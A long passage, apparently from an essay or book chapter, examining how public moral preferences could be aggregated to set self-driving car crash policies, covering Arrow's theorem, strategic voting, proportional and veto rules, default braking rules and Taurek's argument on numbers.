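Arrow's theorem is that no method satisfies all five conditions when there are at least two people and three options. Majority voting on each pair violates the second condition. The Borda count violates the fourth, and an example from Noothigattu and colleagues shows why this would matter on the road. Half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w, and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. Counting one voter from each half, x wins with 6 points and y comes second with 5. If u and v are no longer available, y beats x by 3 points to 2, even though no voter has changed their ranking of the remaining options.

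In both rankings u and v come directly after x, so they could be slight variations on the same swerve. Whom the car hits would then depend on whether the planner happened to generate them. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method of fitting scores to pooled choices, reproduces the Borda ranking, so the same problem can arise without an explicit vote. The prototype avoids it because its average vector scores each outcome separately.

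### Ways around Arrow's theorem

Some decisions avoid Arrow's result because people's rankings follow a pattern. Each person might have a favourite position for the car between the lorry and the cyclist, and like other positions less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority preferences then can't form a cycle, and that with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite position beats every other in a majority vote.

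If five residents want the car to move 0, 10, 20, 30 and 60 cm towards the lorry, the majority choice is 20 cm. It stays at 20 cm even if the last resident asks for 200 cm, whereas the average would rise from 24 to 52 cm. Majority voting therefore suits some everyday questions about distributing risk better than it suits the dramatic cases for which Noothigattu and colleagues designed their system. This pattern can fail if a resident wants the car either to leave a wide gap or not to pass at all, and cycles can return when people vote on position and speed together.

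Averaging vectors avoids Arrow's theorem in a different way, by using more information than rankings contain. Average scores can't produce a cycle, because each outcome gets a single number and numbers have an order. But the method works only if a unit of score means the same for one voter as for another. Arrow thought that comparing different people's utilities was meaningless. The economist Amartya Sen replied that a planner judging social welfare may be justified in using such comparisons. Sen's position seems reasonable for injuries, since we can often tell that one person stands to lose much more than another. It supports the voting prototype less well, because the prototype's units come from how consistently people click.

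A third approach looks for a set of acceptable options rather than a single best one. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options society should consent to, and leave the final choice among them to a later stage. Each voter rates the options and marks those she finds acceptable. In the simplest version, an option passes if at least a fixed share of voters accept it. Dong and colleagues prove that only these threshold rules judge each option independently of the others and meet three basic conditions, such as treating all voters alike.

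Judging each option independently prevents cycles, but it can leave the car without an answer. Suppose everyone in the three groups accepts their first and second choices. Braking, swerving left and swerving right then each have the support of two-thirds of the voters. With a threshold of one half, all three pass and someone still has to choose between them, while with a threshold of 90%, none passes, even though the car will do something regardless.

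### When principles and verdicts conflict

Majorities can also contradict themselves if a regulator tries to avoid these problems by asking people about principles and letting engineers work out what follows. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows this with the example of a court of three judges, who must decide whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke it.

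The same thing can happen with the car and the cyclist. Suppose three residents agree that the car should move 30 cm towards the lorry if, and only if, cyclists suffer worse injuries than passengers in such collisions and passengers ought to accept extra risk to prevent worse injuries to others.

| | Do cyclists suffer worse injuries? | Should passengers accept extra risk? | Should the car move? |
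|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resident 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Resident 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident reasons correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This can happen because a different majority accepts each premise, and only Resident 1 belongs to both. List and Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. With more premises, the group can even reject the conclusion unanimously. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for doing so, but all three employees vote against it.

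The regulator therefore has to choose between counting votes on the premises, which would move the car, and counting votes on the conclusion, which would keep it where it is. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent opinions, count everyone equally, treat every question in the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. If a carmaker published the majority's principles and programmed the majority's verdicts, it would follow public opinion on every question but break its own published rules.

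Moral Machine scenarios resemble votes on the conclusion, while general questions like Bigman and Gray's are closer to votes on the premises. A conflict between the two kinds of survey therefore doesn't prove that individuals contradict themselves. But the discursive dilemma can't explain every conflict. If nearly everyone says that a car should treat men and women equally, yet a majority favors one sex in specific scenarios, some people must be answering the two kinds of question differently, because those who rejected equal treatment are too few to form that majority.

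A car that uses the average vector applies the same weights in every case, so its decisions are always consistent with one another. This consistency sometimes requires the car to decide against the majority, as in the three-voter example.

### Choosing the features

Before anyone votes, designers decide which facts about an outcome the software will record. In the earlier lorry example, moving the car 30 cm shifted one serious injury from the cyclists to the occupants and left the total unchanged. If the software records only the number of serious injuries, every preference vector gives the two positions the same score, however many people vote. Counting injuries to cyclists and occupants separately lets voters give them different weights, so the vote can break the tie.

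Adding a feature also affects the result. An estimated weight is almost never exactly zero, so once the software records sex, the car will probably favor men or women at least slightly, even if most people want it to ignore the difference. People can't express that wish through the choices the Moral Machine gives them. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives, and they also find their list of features too coarse because it leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm. A designer can make the car ignore sex by deleting it from the list, but that is a moral decision made before the vote.

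The way a model combines its features also limits the views it can represent. In the prototype, each feature adds a fixed amount to the score. With the invented weights used earlier, crossing on red would add 0.4 to the score for hitting a group, whether it contained two people or ten, adults or small children. Many people think crossing illegally should count against an adult but not against a five-year-old. The model cannot represent their view without a separate weight for the combination of age and illegal crossing. Designers could add one, but people would then have to judge more cases before the software could estimate it.

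Designers could first ask the public to choose which features a car should consider. Bigman and Gray asked a similar question, about which of two cars to allow on the road, and most people chose the one that ignored personal features. A vote like this would give the feature list some public backing, but because it is a vote on principles, its result could conflict with the same people's verdicts on particular cases. The questionnaire's writers would also decide which features to offer, so a city that used the Moral Machine's list would not learn what people think about cyclists.

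## What happens to minority views when opinions are combined?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, find that averaging people's preference vectors gives a minority less than its proportional share of the decisions in their model, even though averaging can override a majority, as the three-voter example showed. The minority can get nothing once people report their views strategically.

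### How often the minority wins

In the model, everyone in the majority has one preference vector, and everyone in the minority has another. All the vectors have the same length, so only their directions matter. The car averages everyone's vectors and picks the outcome with the higher score. A case is disputed when the two groups prefer different outcomes.

As an invented example, suppose 70% of people care only about injuries to occupants and 30% care only about injuries to cyclists. The average vector then gives occupants a weight of 0.7 and cyclists 0.3. In a disputed case, one manoeuvre is better for the cyclists and the other for the occupants. The car takes the manoeuvre the minority prefers only if the cyclists would gain more than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as the occupants would lose.

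How often that happens depends on the cases the car meets. Feffer and colleagues assume a symmetrical spread of cases. If we draw the difference between two outcomes as an arrow, with one dimension for each feature, the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. A voter prefers the outcome at the arrow's tip if the arrow lies within 90 degrees of the voter's preference vector. Two vectors therefore disagree when the arrow is within 90 degrees of one but not of the other. Such arrows fill two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle between the vectors, so

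share of cases in which two vectors disagree = (2 × angle) / 360° = angle / 180°

The average lies between the two groups' vectors, so whenever the car disagrees with the majority it sides with the minority. To get the minority's share, we divide the cases in which the car and the majority disagree by the cases in which the two groups disagree. The 180s cancel:

minority's share of disputed cases = (angle between majority and average) / (angle between majority and minority)

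In the example the groups are 90 degrees apart. The average is 23.2 degrees from the majority's vector, because the tangent of that angle is 0.3/0.7, and 23.2/90 is about 26%. For other cases, let α be the minority's share of the population and δ the angle between the groups. The angle φ between the majority and the average then satisfies

tan φ = α sin δ / (1 − α + α cos δ)

The table gives the results for a minority of 30%.

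| Angle between the groups | Share of cases in dispute | Angle between majority and average | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 30% |
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

When the two groups nearly agree, the minority wins almost its full 30%. As their views move apart, the opposing parts of their vectors cancel, leaving more of the majority's vector than the minority's. The minority therefore does worst when it disagrees with the majority about nearly everything.

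A minority of almost half does much better. With 49% of the population, it wins about 47% of disputed cases when the groups' views are 150 degrees apart, although it wins none when they are exactly opposed. So on closely divided questions, honest averaging is nearly proportional at most angles. It is also better for minorities than a majority vote on each case, where a minority whose members all agree would lose every disputed case at any angle.

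The percentages depend heavily on cases being spread symmetrically, which is unlikely in real traffic. In the earlier lorry example, moving the car 30 cm spares one cyclist for every occupant injured. That ratio of 1 is well below 2.3, so the people who care only about cyclists would lose every time the car made that pass. If the move spared three cyclists for every occupant injured, they would win every time.

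### When people misreport their views

Honesty is another assumption, and averaging gives people a reason to abandon it. In the cyclist example, suppose that the minority reports its true vector, with a weight of 1 on protecting cyclists and 0 on protecting occupants. The majority could respond by reporting 0.90 for occupants and −0.43 for cyclists, as though it wanted cyclists to be hurt. The average weight on cyclists is then

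(0.7 × −0.43) + (0.3 × 1) ≈ 0

The car now ignores cyclists, as the majority wanted. Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can always choose a report that makes the average equal the majority's true vector.

In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each group submits a definite report and neither could do better by changing its own. If the average differed from the majority's true vector, the majority could do better by switching to a report that makes the two match, so the original reports would not be an equilibrium. In every pure-strategy equilibrium, therefore, the average matches the majority's true vector and the majority wins 100% of disputed cases.

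The minority can't regain its influence by exaggerating too. A minority of 30% can pull the average at most 25.4 degrees away from the majority's report, and in the example the majority has already shifted its report by exactly that amount.

An equilibrium exists only when the two groups are less than 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)) apart, which is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30% and about 106 degrees for one of 49%. Beyond that angle, the majority's counterweight is so extreme that the minority gains by pulling the average round from the other side, which forces the majority to change its report again. The model therefore predicts instability, with no guaranteed winner, when the public is both closely divided and strongly opposed.

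Feffer and colleagues treat each group as a single player, but argue informally that members would not need to conspire, because each person would only have to know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Visitors to the Moral Machine did not have this knowledge or any reason to use it. A cycling organisation or a carmakers' association would have both the knowledge and a reason to use it if a regulator announced that a survey would set the weights.

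### Medians and randomly chosen voters

A median is harder to manipulate than an average, as the vote on the car's lane position showed. The coordinate-wise median uses the middle voter's weight for each feature. In the two-group model, nobody gains by lying about their weights, but the middle voter always belongs to the majority, so the minority loses every disputed case even when everyone is honest. The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to everyone's vectors. It also gives complete control to a majority whose members all have the same vector, and Feffer and colleagues cite a proof that people can sometimes manipulate it.

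Another method, which economists call random dictatorship, picks one person at random and applies that person's preferences to everyone. A minority of 30% has a 30% chance of deciding, however far its views are from the majority's. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's stated preferences matter only if that person is picked, and in that case stating them honestly gets the person what they want.

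So random dictatorship is proportional and strategy-proof, but few people would accept it for cars. A single draw for the whole fleet would give the minority either every disputed case or none. A new draw before each crash would let each side decide some cases, but two cars could treat identical crashes differently. In a diverse population, either kind of draw could also select someone who wants cars to hit homeless people first. The economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted in 1973 that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions", and Feffer and colleagues suggest that the ethics of self-driving cars may be such a decision.

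### Keeping score over many decisions

A more orderly way to share out decisions is to record who has won so far. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies a group that makes a series of choices, with every voter approving some of the options in each round. If the most popular option always wins, a fixed bloc of 51% gets its way in every round. Chandak and colleagues instead require, roughly, that a group which makes up α% of the voters and agrees in every round should approve of the winning option in at least α% of rounds.

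Sequential Phragmén, a rule based on a voting method from the 1890s, achieves a version of this. Each decision creates a load of 1, which is split equally among the voters who approved the chosen option. The rule picks the option that keeps the heaviest individual load as small as possible. Suppose seven voters always want one thing and three always want another. A win for the seven adds 1/7 to each of their loads, and a win for the three adds 1/3 to each of theirs. The seven win rounds 1 and 2. A third win would raise their loads to 3/7, which is more than 1/3, so the three win round 3. After ten rounds, the majority has won seven and the minority three.

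The rule works without information about future rounds, as any rule used on the road must. Chandak and colleagues also study two rules with guarantees that are stronger in some respects, but one requires the number of rounds in advance and the other requires everyone's preferences in every round.

The researchers tested the rules on Moral Machine data. Individual visitors had made too few choices for reliable models, so the researchers trained one model for each of 197 countries and let the models vote. In each of 100 rounds, every model approved its favourite of 100 options. Random options would have produced very similar votes, so they generated options on which the countries disagreed. They also trained a single combined model on an equal number of answers from every country.

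The combined model chose the most popular option in 84% of the rounds, so taking equal samples from all countries had not blended their views proportionally. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more equally, and countries near the bottom of the distribution approved more of the decisions. In separate tests on American election data, one proportional rule gave a more equal result with almost no loss of average satisfaction.

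Strategic reporting remains a problem because no proportional rule of this kind can fully prevent it. A voter can sometimes gain by hiding support for an option that will win anyway and saving their influence for later decisions. Whoever sets the order of the decisions may also be able to change the results.

### Averaging angles

A car that tracks how often each group has won has to treat similar cases differently over time. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose a fixed vector that is still proportional. This vector is the angular mean, the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors. With a 70% majority and a 30% minority, it lies 30% of the way from the majority's vector to the minority's. By the formula above, the minority then wins exactly 30% of disputed cases, however far apart the groups are.

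The guarantee is weaker with more groups because it also counts comparisons on which everybody agrees. Baharav and colleagues prove that, if cases are symmetrically distributed, a group with a share α of the population will agree with the collective ranking on at least a share α of all comparisons. Ordinary averaging already meets this guarantee in the 90-degree example, where the minority agrees with the car in 63% of all cases but wins only 26% of the disputed ones.

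In the original Moral Machine data, the choice of method hardly mattered. The vectors of 137 countries were only about 21 degrees apart on average, and even the worst-off country agreed with about 81% of the comparisons under every method tested. Baharav and colleagues then created a high-disagreement version by keeping only the two features that divided the countries most. The guarantee entitled each country to agree with 1/137 of the comparisons, or about 0.7%. The worst-off country agreed with about 0.3% under the ordinary average and about 1.4% under the angular mean. The angular mean therefore meets the guarantee, but it gives that country little representation, since the country still loses more than 98% of comparisons. A more flexible rule, which adjusts its ranking for each batch of options, raised the worst-off country's share to about 22%.

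The angular mean has no known formula, so a computer has to approximate it. Groups can also still manipulate it by misreporting their preferences. If the minority reports a vector 90 degrees from the majority's true one, the majority can bring the angular mean back to its own preference by reporting a vector about 39 degrees to the other side of its true one.

### A fair share of fatal decisions

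Proportional rules suit some repeated decisions. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a university department where 20% of the staff work on one topic, so at least one of every five new hires should work on it too. The staff who lose this year can expect to win later, which gives them a reason to accept the arrangement.

In a crash, however, the person harmed is usually not a voter whose turn it was to be overruled. Suppose that 70% of a town thinks a car should never swerve into a bystander, and 30% thinks it should if this saves two other people. Under Sequential Phragmén, the car would spare the bystander in the first two crashes and hit the bystander in the third. Treating voters proportionally therefore treats potential victims unequally, and the third bystander could reasonably ask why earlier crashes should count against her.

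Even a minority might object to a proportional rule, which would let each group decide a share of disputed crashes equal to its share of the vote. If 30% of voters wanted cars to swerve into a bystander to save a greater number of people, cars would swerve in about three of every ten such cases. People who believe swerving is wrong would object to those three, and people who believe the car must save the greater number would object to the other seven. The rule could also empower prejudiced minorities. If 5% of voters wanted cars to sacrifice homeless people, they could decide one disputed crash in twenty. And unavoidable-harm cases are so rare that a town might wait decades for its third, which may be too few cases to give each group its share.

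The argument for proportionality is much stronger when the dispute concerns everyday risk, which a car can divide. Suppose 70% of residents want the car to pass midway between a lorry and a cyclist, and 30% want it 30 cm nearer the lorry. The car could move 30 cm on three passes in ten, or 9 cm on every pass. If the risk changes in proportion to the distance, both policies lead to the same number of injuries, but the 9 cm policy gives every cyclist the same protection. It also gives the minority part of what it wants on every pass.

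Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula alone can reconcile deeply conflicting values. They recommend giving disadvantaged groups a real voice and letting people deliberate, alongside any vote.

### Which options may society permit?

A minority may care more about preventing the outcomes it finds intolerable than about winning its share of disputes. This concern shapes the collective consent model of Dong and colleagues, which picks a set of acceptable options instead of a single best one.

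The model's simplest rule, an approval threshold, considers only how many voters accept an option. It does not distinguish forty people who mildly dislike an option for unrelated reasons from forty who all consider it among the worst. Dong and colleagues therefore add a minority veto, adapted from work that the French economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. A group can block an option if it meets two conditions:

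- No member of the group accepts the option.
- The members all prefer the same large set of alternatives to it. For a group of s people out of n, this set must contain more than a share 1 − s/n of all the options.

A group of 20 voters in 100 has a veto power of 20%, so it can block options in its shared bottom fifth. To block an option, all 20 must prefer the same alternatives to it, and those alternatives must make up more than 80% of the options. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) recounts Moulin's result that veto power in proportion to a group's size always leaves at least one option unblocked.

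This result depends on the requirement that members prefer the *same* alternatives. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example of how every option can be vetoed without it. One voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. The first voter vetoes c and the second vetoes a. Together they would also veto b, because each prefers something else to it. Under Moulin's rule b survives, because they do not agree on what would be better.

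The minority veto has the opposite weakness to the threshold, since it can permit an option that almost nobody accepts. Dong and colleagues combine the two in the *approval-weighted veto core*, the set of options that remain when a group's veto power is its size divided by the number of people who accept the option it wants to block, instead of by the whole population. If 20 people object to an option and the other 80 all accept it, the objectors' veto power is 20/80, or 25%. If only 50 accept it, the same 20 people have a veto power of 40%. A majority that rejects an option can always block it, because it outnumbers the option's supporters. At most n − s of n people can accept an option that s people reject, so s objectors, up to half the population, are guaranteed a veto power of s/(n − s). The table compares this with doubling everyone's proportional veto, which also lets a majority block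 anything it rejects.

| Objectors out of 100 | Proportional veto | Approval-weighted veto | Doubled veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 40 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 49 | 49% | 96% | 98% |

Under the weighted rule, a small group can block little more than its proportional share of the options. But all these vetoes apply to a share of the listed options, which gives power to whoever writes the list. Suppose the list contains 100 positions for the car, and 20 cyclists use a proportional veto to block roughly the 20 nearest to the bicycle. If the designers add 100 even closer positions, the cyclists can block about 40 of the 200. They would use their whole veto on the new positions, and the ones they blocked before would pass.

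Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-Approval Veto*, find that strong veto rights for minorities lead to high metric distortion, which measures how much worse a rule's choice can be than the best option for everyone when the rule uses only voters' rankings. They propose rules with an adjustable level of protection. Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful, but a group could try to block a tolerable option by pretending to find it unacceptable.

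### Consent in the Moral Machine data

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on 60 artificial elections based on the Moral Machine, and every election included at least one policy that all the voters approved. The voters were mathematical models of 137 countries, so their unanimous approval does not show that people agree on this divisive subject. Each model had 24 weights estimated from the choices of Moral Machine visitors from that country. The candidates in each election were 100 randomly generated policies, each with its own 24 weights.

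The researchers generated the approvals from country models instead of asking people which policies they would accept. In half of the elections, each country approved the 20, 30 or 40 policies that scored highest on its own weights. In the other half, it approved any policy that agreed with it on more than half of the dilemmas about which it had a strong opinion. The first method makes every country approve a fixed number of policies, even if its people would find all of them intolerable. The models also average out disagreements among people in the same country. Because the models are so similar, their unanimous approval is weak evidence that the people of even one country would agree.

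In all 60 test elections, the proportional veto alone permitted at least one policy without majority approval. In a typical election, only 28% of the countries approved of the least popular policy it permitted, compared with 61% for the least popular policy permitted by the approval-weighted rule. Both rules also permitted many policies that some countries rejected, although unanimously approved ones were available. Dong and colleagues therefore add a step that compares the remaining policies in pairs, and in these elections it left only unanimously approved ones.

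A closely divided public is a harder test. Suppose the car can take any of 100 positions, numbered from the cyclist's side to the lorry's. Of 100 residents, 51 want the car as far from the lorry as possible and accept only positions 1 to 50. The other 49 want it as far from the cyclist as possible and accept only 51 to 100. A majority vote would put the car at position 1, right beside the cyclist. The proportional veto lets each group block its least favourite positions, which leaves only 49 and 50, in the middle of the gap. The approval-weighted veto gives the two groups enough power to block all 100. The car could still wait behind the cyclist, but only if the designers had included waiting as an option.

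## Can a car avoid a contested decision?

Waiting behind the cyclist is attractive because it seems to spare designers the choice between the cyclist and the people in the car. The same idea could serve as a general policy for contested decisions. As an argument, it has three steps:

1. Nobody should decide who bears grave harm without broad acceptance from the people at risk.
2. Contested decisions lack broad acceptance, because a large part of the public opposes each option.
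3. So designers should not make contested decisions.

The first step is plausible because pedestrians can't choose which cars they meet. The second, which looks true by definition, depends on whether people must accept the outcome of a decision or only the procedure behind it. People who lose a fair election dislike the result but usually still have reason to accept how the voters reached it. Philosophers call this property of a decision its *legitimacy*. A contested decision can pass the test if accepting the procedure is enough. If people must accept the outcome itself, today's roads fail too, because nobody ever agreed to the way human drivers spread risk.

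The conclusion also assumes that designers can avoid making the decision. A council that can't agree on a monument can decide not to build one, but a car travelling at 50 km/h towards two people will hit one, both or neither, whether or not anyone has decided what it should do.

### The dislike of machine decisions

Many people object to machines making such decisions at all. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), report nine online studies of Americans and Canadians. In the first, about 240 people read that either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car model. They rated how acceptable this was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.33 for the human driver and 2.80 for the program.

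Bigman and Gray ran further studies that stated the outcome, in case people objected to machines only because they expected them to decide badly. In one, a risky operation saved a child from paralysis. Participants still rated the decision to operate as less acceptable when a computer system made it (2.71) than when a doctor did (3.43). The gap was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel.

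Better performance reduced the aversion only when people could see the comparison. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95%. When each participant rated only one decision-maker, the higher success rate made no significant difference. Robotaxi companies regularly publish comparisons with human drivers, so they may meet less resistance than the driving study suggests.

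These results support a broader conclusion than the avoidance argument requires. Someone who thinks machines shouldn't make moral decisions would presumably object even when nearly everyone agrees on the answer, for example that a car should hit a dog rather than a child. The driving study also described the program as making the decisions itself, and participants might have answered differently if told that engineers and regulators would write the rules years earlier. And 2.80 is only slightly below the middle of the scale, so the study is better evidence of a strong preference for human drivers than of a firm rejection of programs.

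### Three meanings of "avoid"

A carmaker that promises to avoid contested decisions could mean that nobody will choose between victims. It could do this by preventing the situation from arising, fixing one manoeuvre for every emergency, or leaving the result to chance. It could instead mean that the car will choose without using a contested reason, such as a person's age. Or it could mean that each driver or owner will decide, rather than one party deciding for everyone.

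Cars designed to avoid a contested decision can behave quite differently. A car that ignores age may still choose between two groups by counting the people in each, while a car that obeys its owner may consider age if the owner wants it to. Each method also leaves designers or lawmakers with something to decide, which is sometimes as contested as the original decision.

### Driving more cautiously

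Slowing down comes closest to removing the choice. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is reasonable on a dry road. It needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only about 9 metres from 30 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time, so its software never has to compare the pedestrian with anyone else. The faster car hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h unless it swerves.

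Driving more slowly to avoid emergencies makes journeys longer. A 10 km journey takes 12 minutes at 50 km/h and 20 minutes at 30 km/h. Someone has to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, and people disagree about that too, as they do about speed limits. At walking pace almost no emergencies would remain, but few people would use the car. If they went back to driving themselves, more people could die than if the self-driving car had gone a little faster.

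Banning self-driving cars would be the most cautious way to avoid contested decisions, but it could leave more people injured. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 100 people a year in a city, and self-driving cars would injure 20. In one of those 20 cases, the car would have had to choose between two people. A city that banned the cars to prevent that one choice would accept 80 additional injuries. A ban is much easier to justify when a company can't show that its cars are safer than human drivers, but that justification doesn't depend on whether people disagree about whom a car should hit.

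Caution works best where a short delay removes a lot of risk, such as outside a school or behind a cyclist on a narrow road. It can't prevent every emergency, because a lorry can cross into the car's lane however slowly the car is going.

### Braking in the lane

For the emergencies that remain, a designer can set a *default rule*, a manoeuvre fixed in advance, such as braking without leaving the lane. The car then does not need to compare the people it might hit.

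A default rule, such as braking in the lane, still affects who dies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of cars meets 100 emergencies in which people are in the lane ahead. Braking in the lane would kill 40 of these people. Swerving onto the pavement would spare everyone in the lane but kill 10 people standing beside it. A company that installs the braking rule accepts 30 more deaths and determines who will die, even if nobody at the company ever discussed the victims.

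A company might not escape blame by arguing that a car which stays in its lane merely fails to save people. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, consider a car that can either continue and kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill one passer-by. They think the law could excuse a human driver who continued, provided she had not created the danger, because the law condemns deliberately causing a death more than failing to prevent one. They doubt that a programmer could use this excuse, because the programmer deliberately chooses the rule that will kill more people, while the driver only fails to turn the wheel.

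However, choosing a rule in advance does not always turn an omission into a killing. A hospital that forbids surgeons to kill one patient for his organs knows in advance that other patients will die, but few people would say that the hospital kills them. A better reason to reject the company's excuse comes from Foot's tram driver, who kills someone whichever track he takes. The company is in a similar position because its own car runs over the pedestrians in the lane, whereas the hospital's patients die of illness.

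In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović argues that cars should have no rules for choosing one human life over another. He concedes that a compulsory rule to minimise harm would save more lives, but compares it to letting a hospital kill a healthy visitor and give his organs to five patients. He argues that even a utilitarian would reject that practice, because it would spread fear through the whole population. He considers the reply that people would worry less if a rule made everyone safer, and answers that someone could defend the organ scheme the same way.

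The comparison fits a car that swerves into someone who was safe on the pavement, but not a car whose possible victims are all in its path already. Bracanović also defines his preferred car only by what it can't do. In an emergency, a car without such rules will still brake, steer or carry on, and its makers can find out which by testing it. Someone therefore has to write a default rule for his proposal.

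A default can still be the best policy. People on the pavement would know that no car will steer at them, drivers behind would know what to expect, and a regulator could easily test whether a car follows the default. The car would not have to make a split-second estimate, possibly a wrong one, of who would die. If Davnall is right that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, a gap of 40 deaths to 10 would never occur.

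But if the gap did occur, predictability alone could hardly justify it. Braking cars would kill 40 people in 100 emergencies, while swerving cars would kill 40 in 400, so the braking rule would have to prevent three-quarters of the emergencies that swerving cars would meet just to equal their death toll. A defender of the rule would probably have to argue that the 10 people on the pavement have a right not to be run over for the sake of others, and that this right outweighs 30 additional deaths. Many people would accept that argument if braking killed 12 people and swerving killed 10, but at 40 and 10 the default is itself likely to be a contested decision.

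### Ignoring certain facts about people

A *feature-blind rule* forbids a car from using certain facts about people, such as age or sex. When British and American surveys offered equal treatment as an option, large majorities wanted cars to ignore most personal features, so such a rule would often have the broad acceptance that the avoidance argument requires.

Bracanović adds a reason based on privacy and trust. He imagines a compulsory system that uses data on people's health, age, profession, number of children and criminal record. He argues that the public would find the collection of such data intimidating. Not collecting it would also prevent its misuse. If the system relied on machine learning, he argues, officials might be unable to explain its decisions, and people would then suspect discrimination or corruption.

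It is hard to define what it means for a car to ignore a fact such as a person's age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision kills 10% of young adults and 30% of people over 80, and that a car must hit one or the other. Software that minimises expected deaths will always hit the young adult, even though its designers gave age no moral weight. If they also remove age from the injury estimates, the software will estimate the same risk of death for both people. The car will then hit the older person about half the time, and the average chance of a death will rise from 10% to 20%.

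Designers have to decide whether the car should avoid using age for any purpose or only avoid valuing people by age. A complete ban would be unwise, because children move less predictably than adults and a car should slow down near them. But once the software recognises children to predict their movements, only the design of the rest of the system prevents it from also using that information to choose whom to hit.

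Feature-blind rules also leave many contested decisions unresolved. In the lorry example, a car that ignores whether an injured person is a cyclist or an occupant has no reason to prefer either position, so a designer still has to choose one.

### Handing control to a person

Since people dislike machines making these decisions, one alternative is to let a person make them. In another study by Bigman and Gray, 100 people read about the risky operation and chose who should decide whether to perform it. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor advised by the computer. Most people were therefore willing to involve a machine as long as a human made the final decision.

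A doctor has time to read the advice, but someone in a car usually does not. If a passenger needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, a car going 50 km/h travels about 70 metres before she has control. A child who steps out 15 metres ahead leaves about one second to react. The car therefore needs a rule for what to do before the passenger takes over, and in most emergencies that rule will determine the outcome. The passenger may then be blamed for a crash she had no real chance to prevent. A robotaxi may have no one on board who can drive, and a remote operator would also need time to understand the scene.

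Handover makes more sense when the situation develops slowly. The six-minute attack on a stationary Waymo car in San Francisco, for example, lasted long enough for a remote operator to look at the cameras and decide whether the car could edge past the attacker. Designers would still have to decide when the car should call for help and what it should do while it waits.

### Drawing lots

A car could also choose between possible victims at random. The philosophical case for this comes from Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), which is about rescue rather than driving. Taurek imagines that he owns a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people think Taurek should save the five, but he denies that he has a duty to do so.

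Taurek first supposes that the drug belongs to David. He argues that David would wrong nobody by using it to save himself. If the five tell David that five deaths would be worse than one, he can reasonably ask, "Worse for whom?" Taurek then supposes that he himself owns the drug and that David is his friend. If David was free to save himself, his friend should be free to save him too. A real duty to save the five would not disappear merely because the drug's owner liked David, so Taurek concludes that the numbers alone create no duty.

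If all six are strangers to him, he would flip a coin, because this gives each person an equal chance of survival and so best expresses equal concern. He would do the same if the choice were between saving fifty people and saving one. Each person who dies loses one life, and nobody's loss is fifty times as great because forty-nine others die too.

The usual objection is that numbers must matter at some point. The philosopher John T. Sanders illustrates this by weighing one person against ten billion. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that ignoring numbers also leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose a rescuer can save only Ann, only Ben, or both Ben and Cara. If numbers never count, the rescuer could flip a coin between Ann and Ben, and also between Ann and the pair. But saving the pair is plainly better than saving Ben alone, since Ben lives either way. Taurek admits in a footnote that it is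 not obvious how his view would handle overlapping groups like these.

*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* proposes a compromise in which numbers count, but the value of tossing a coin can sometimes outweigh the value of saving the larger group. Its example is a choice between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001.

The objection from numbers is stronger for cars than for the drug, because designers write the rule before anyone knows who will be in which group. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people has a 50% chance of surviving under the coin toss and about an 83% chance if the rule is to save the five. David can't yet complain that he is the one, because nobody knows who will be in his position. This argument is weaker if some people are more likely than others to be the one. For example, a cyclist who always rides alone could fairly say that a rule to save the larger group will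 usually count against her.

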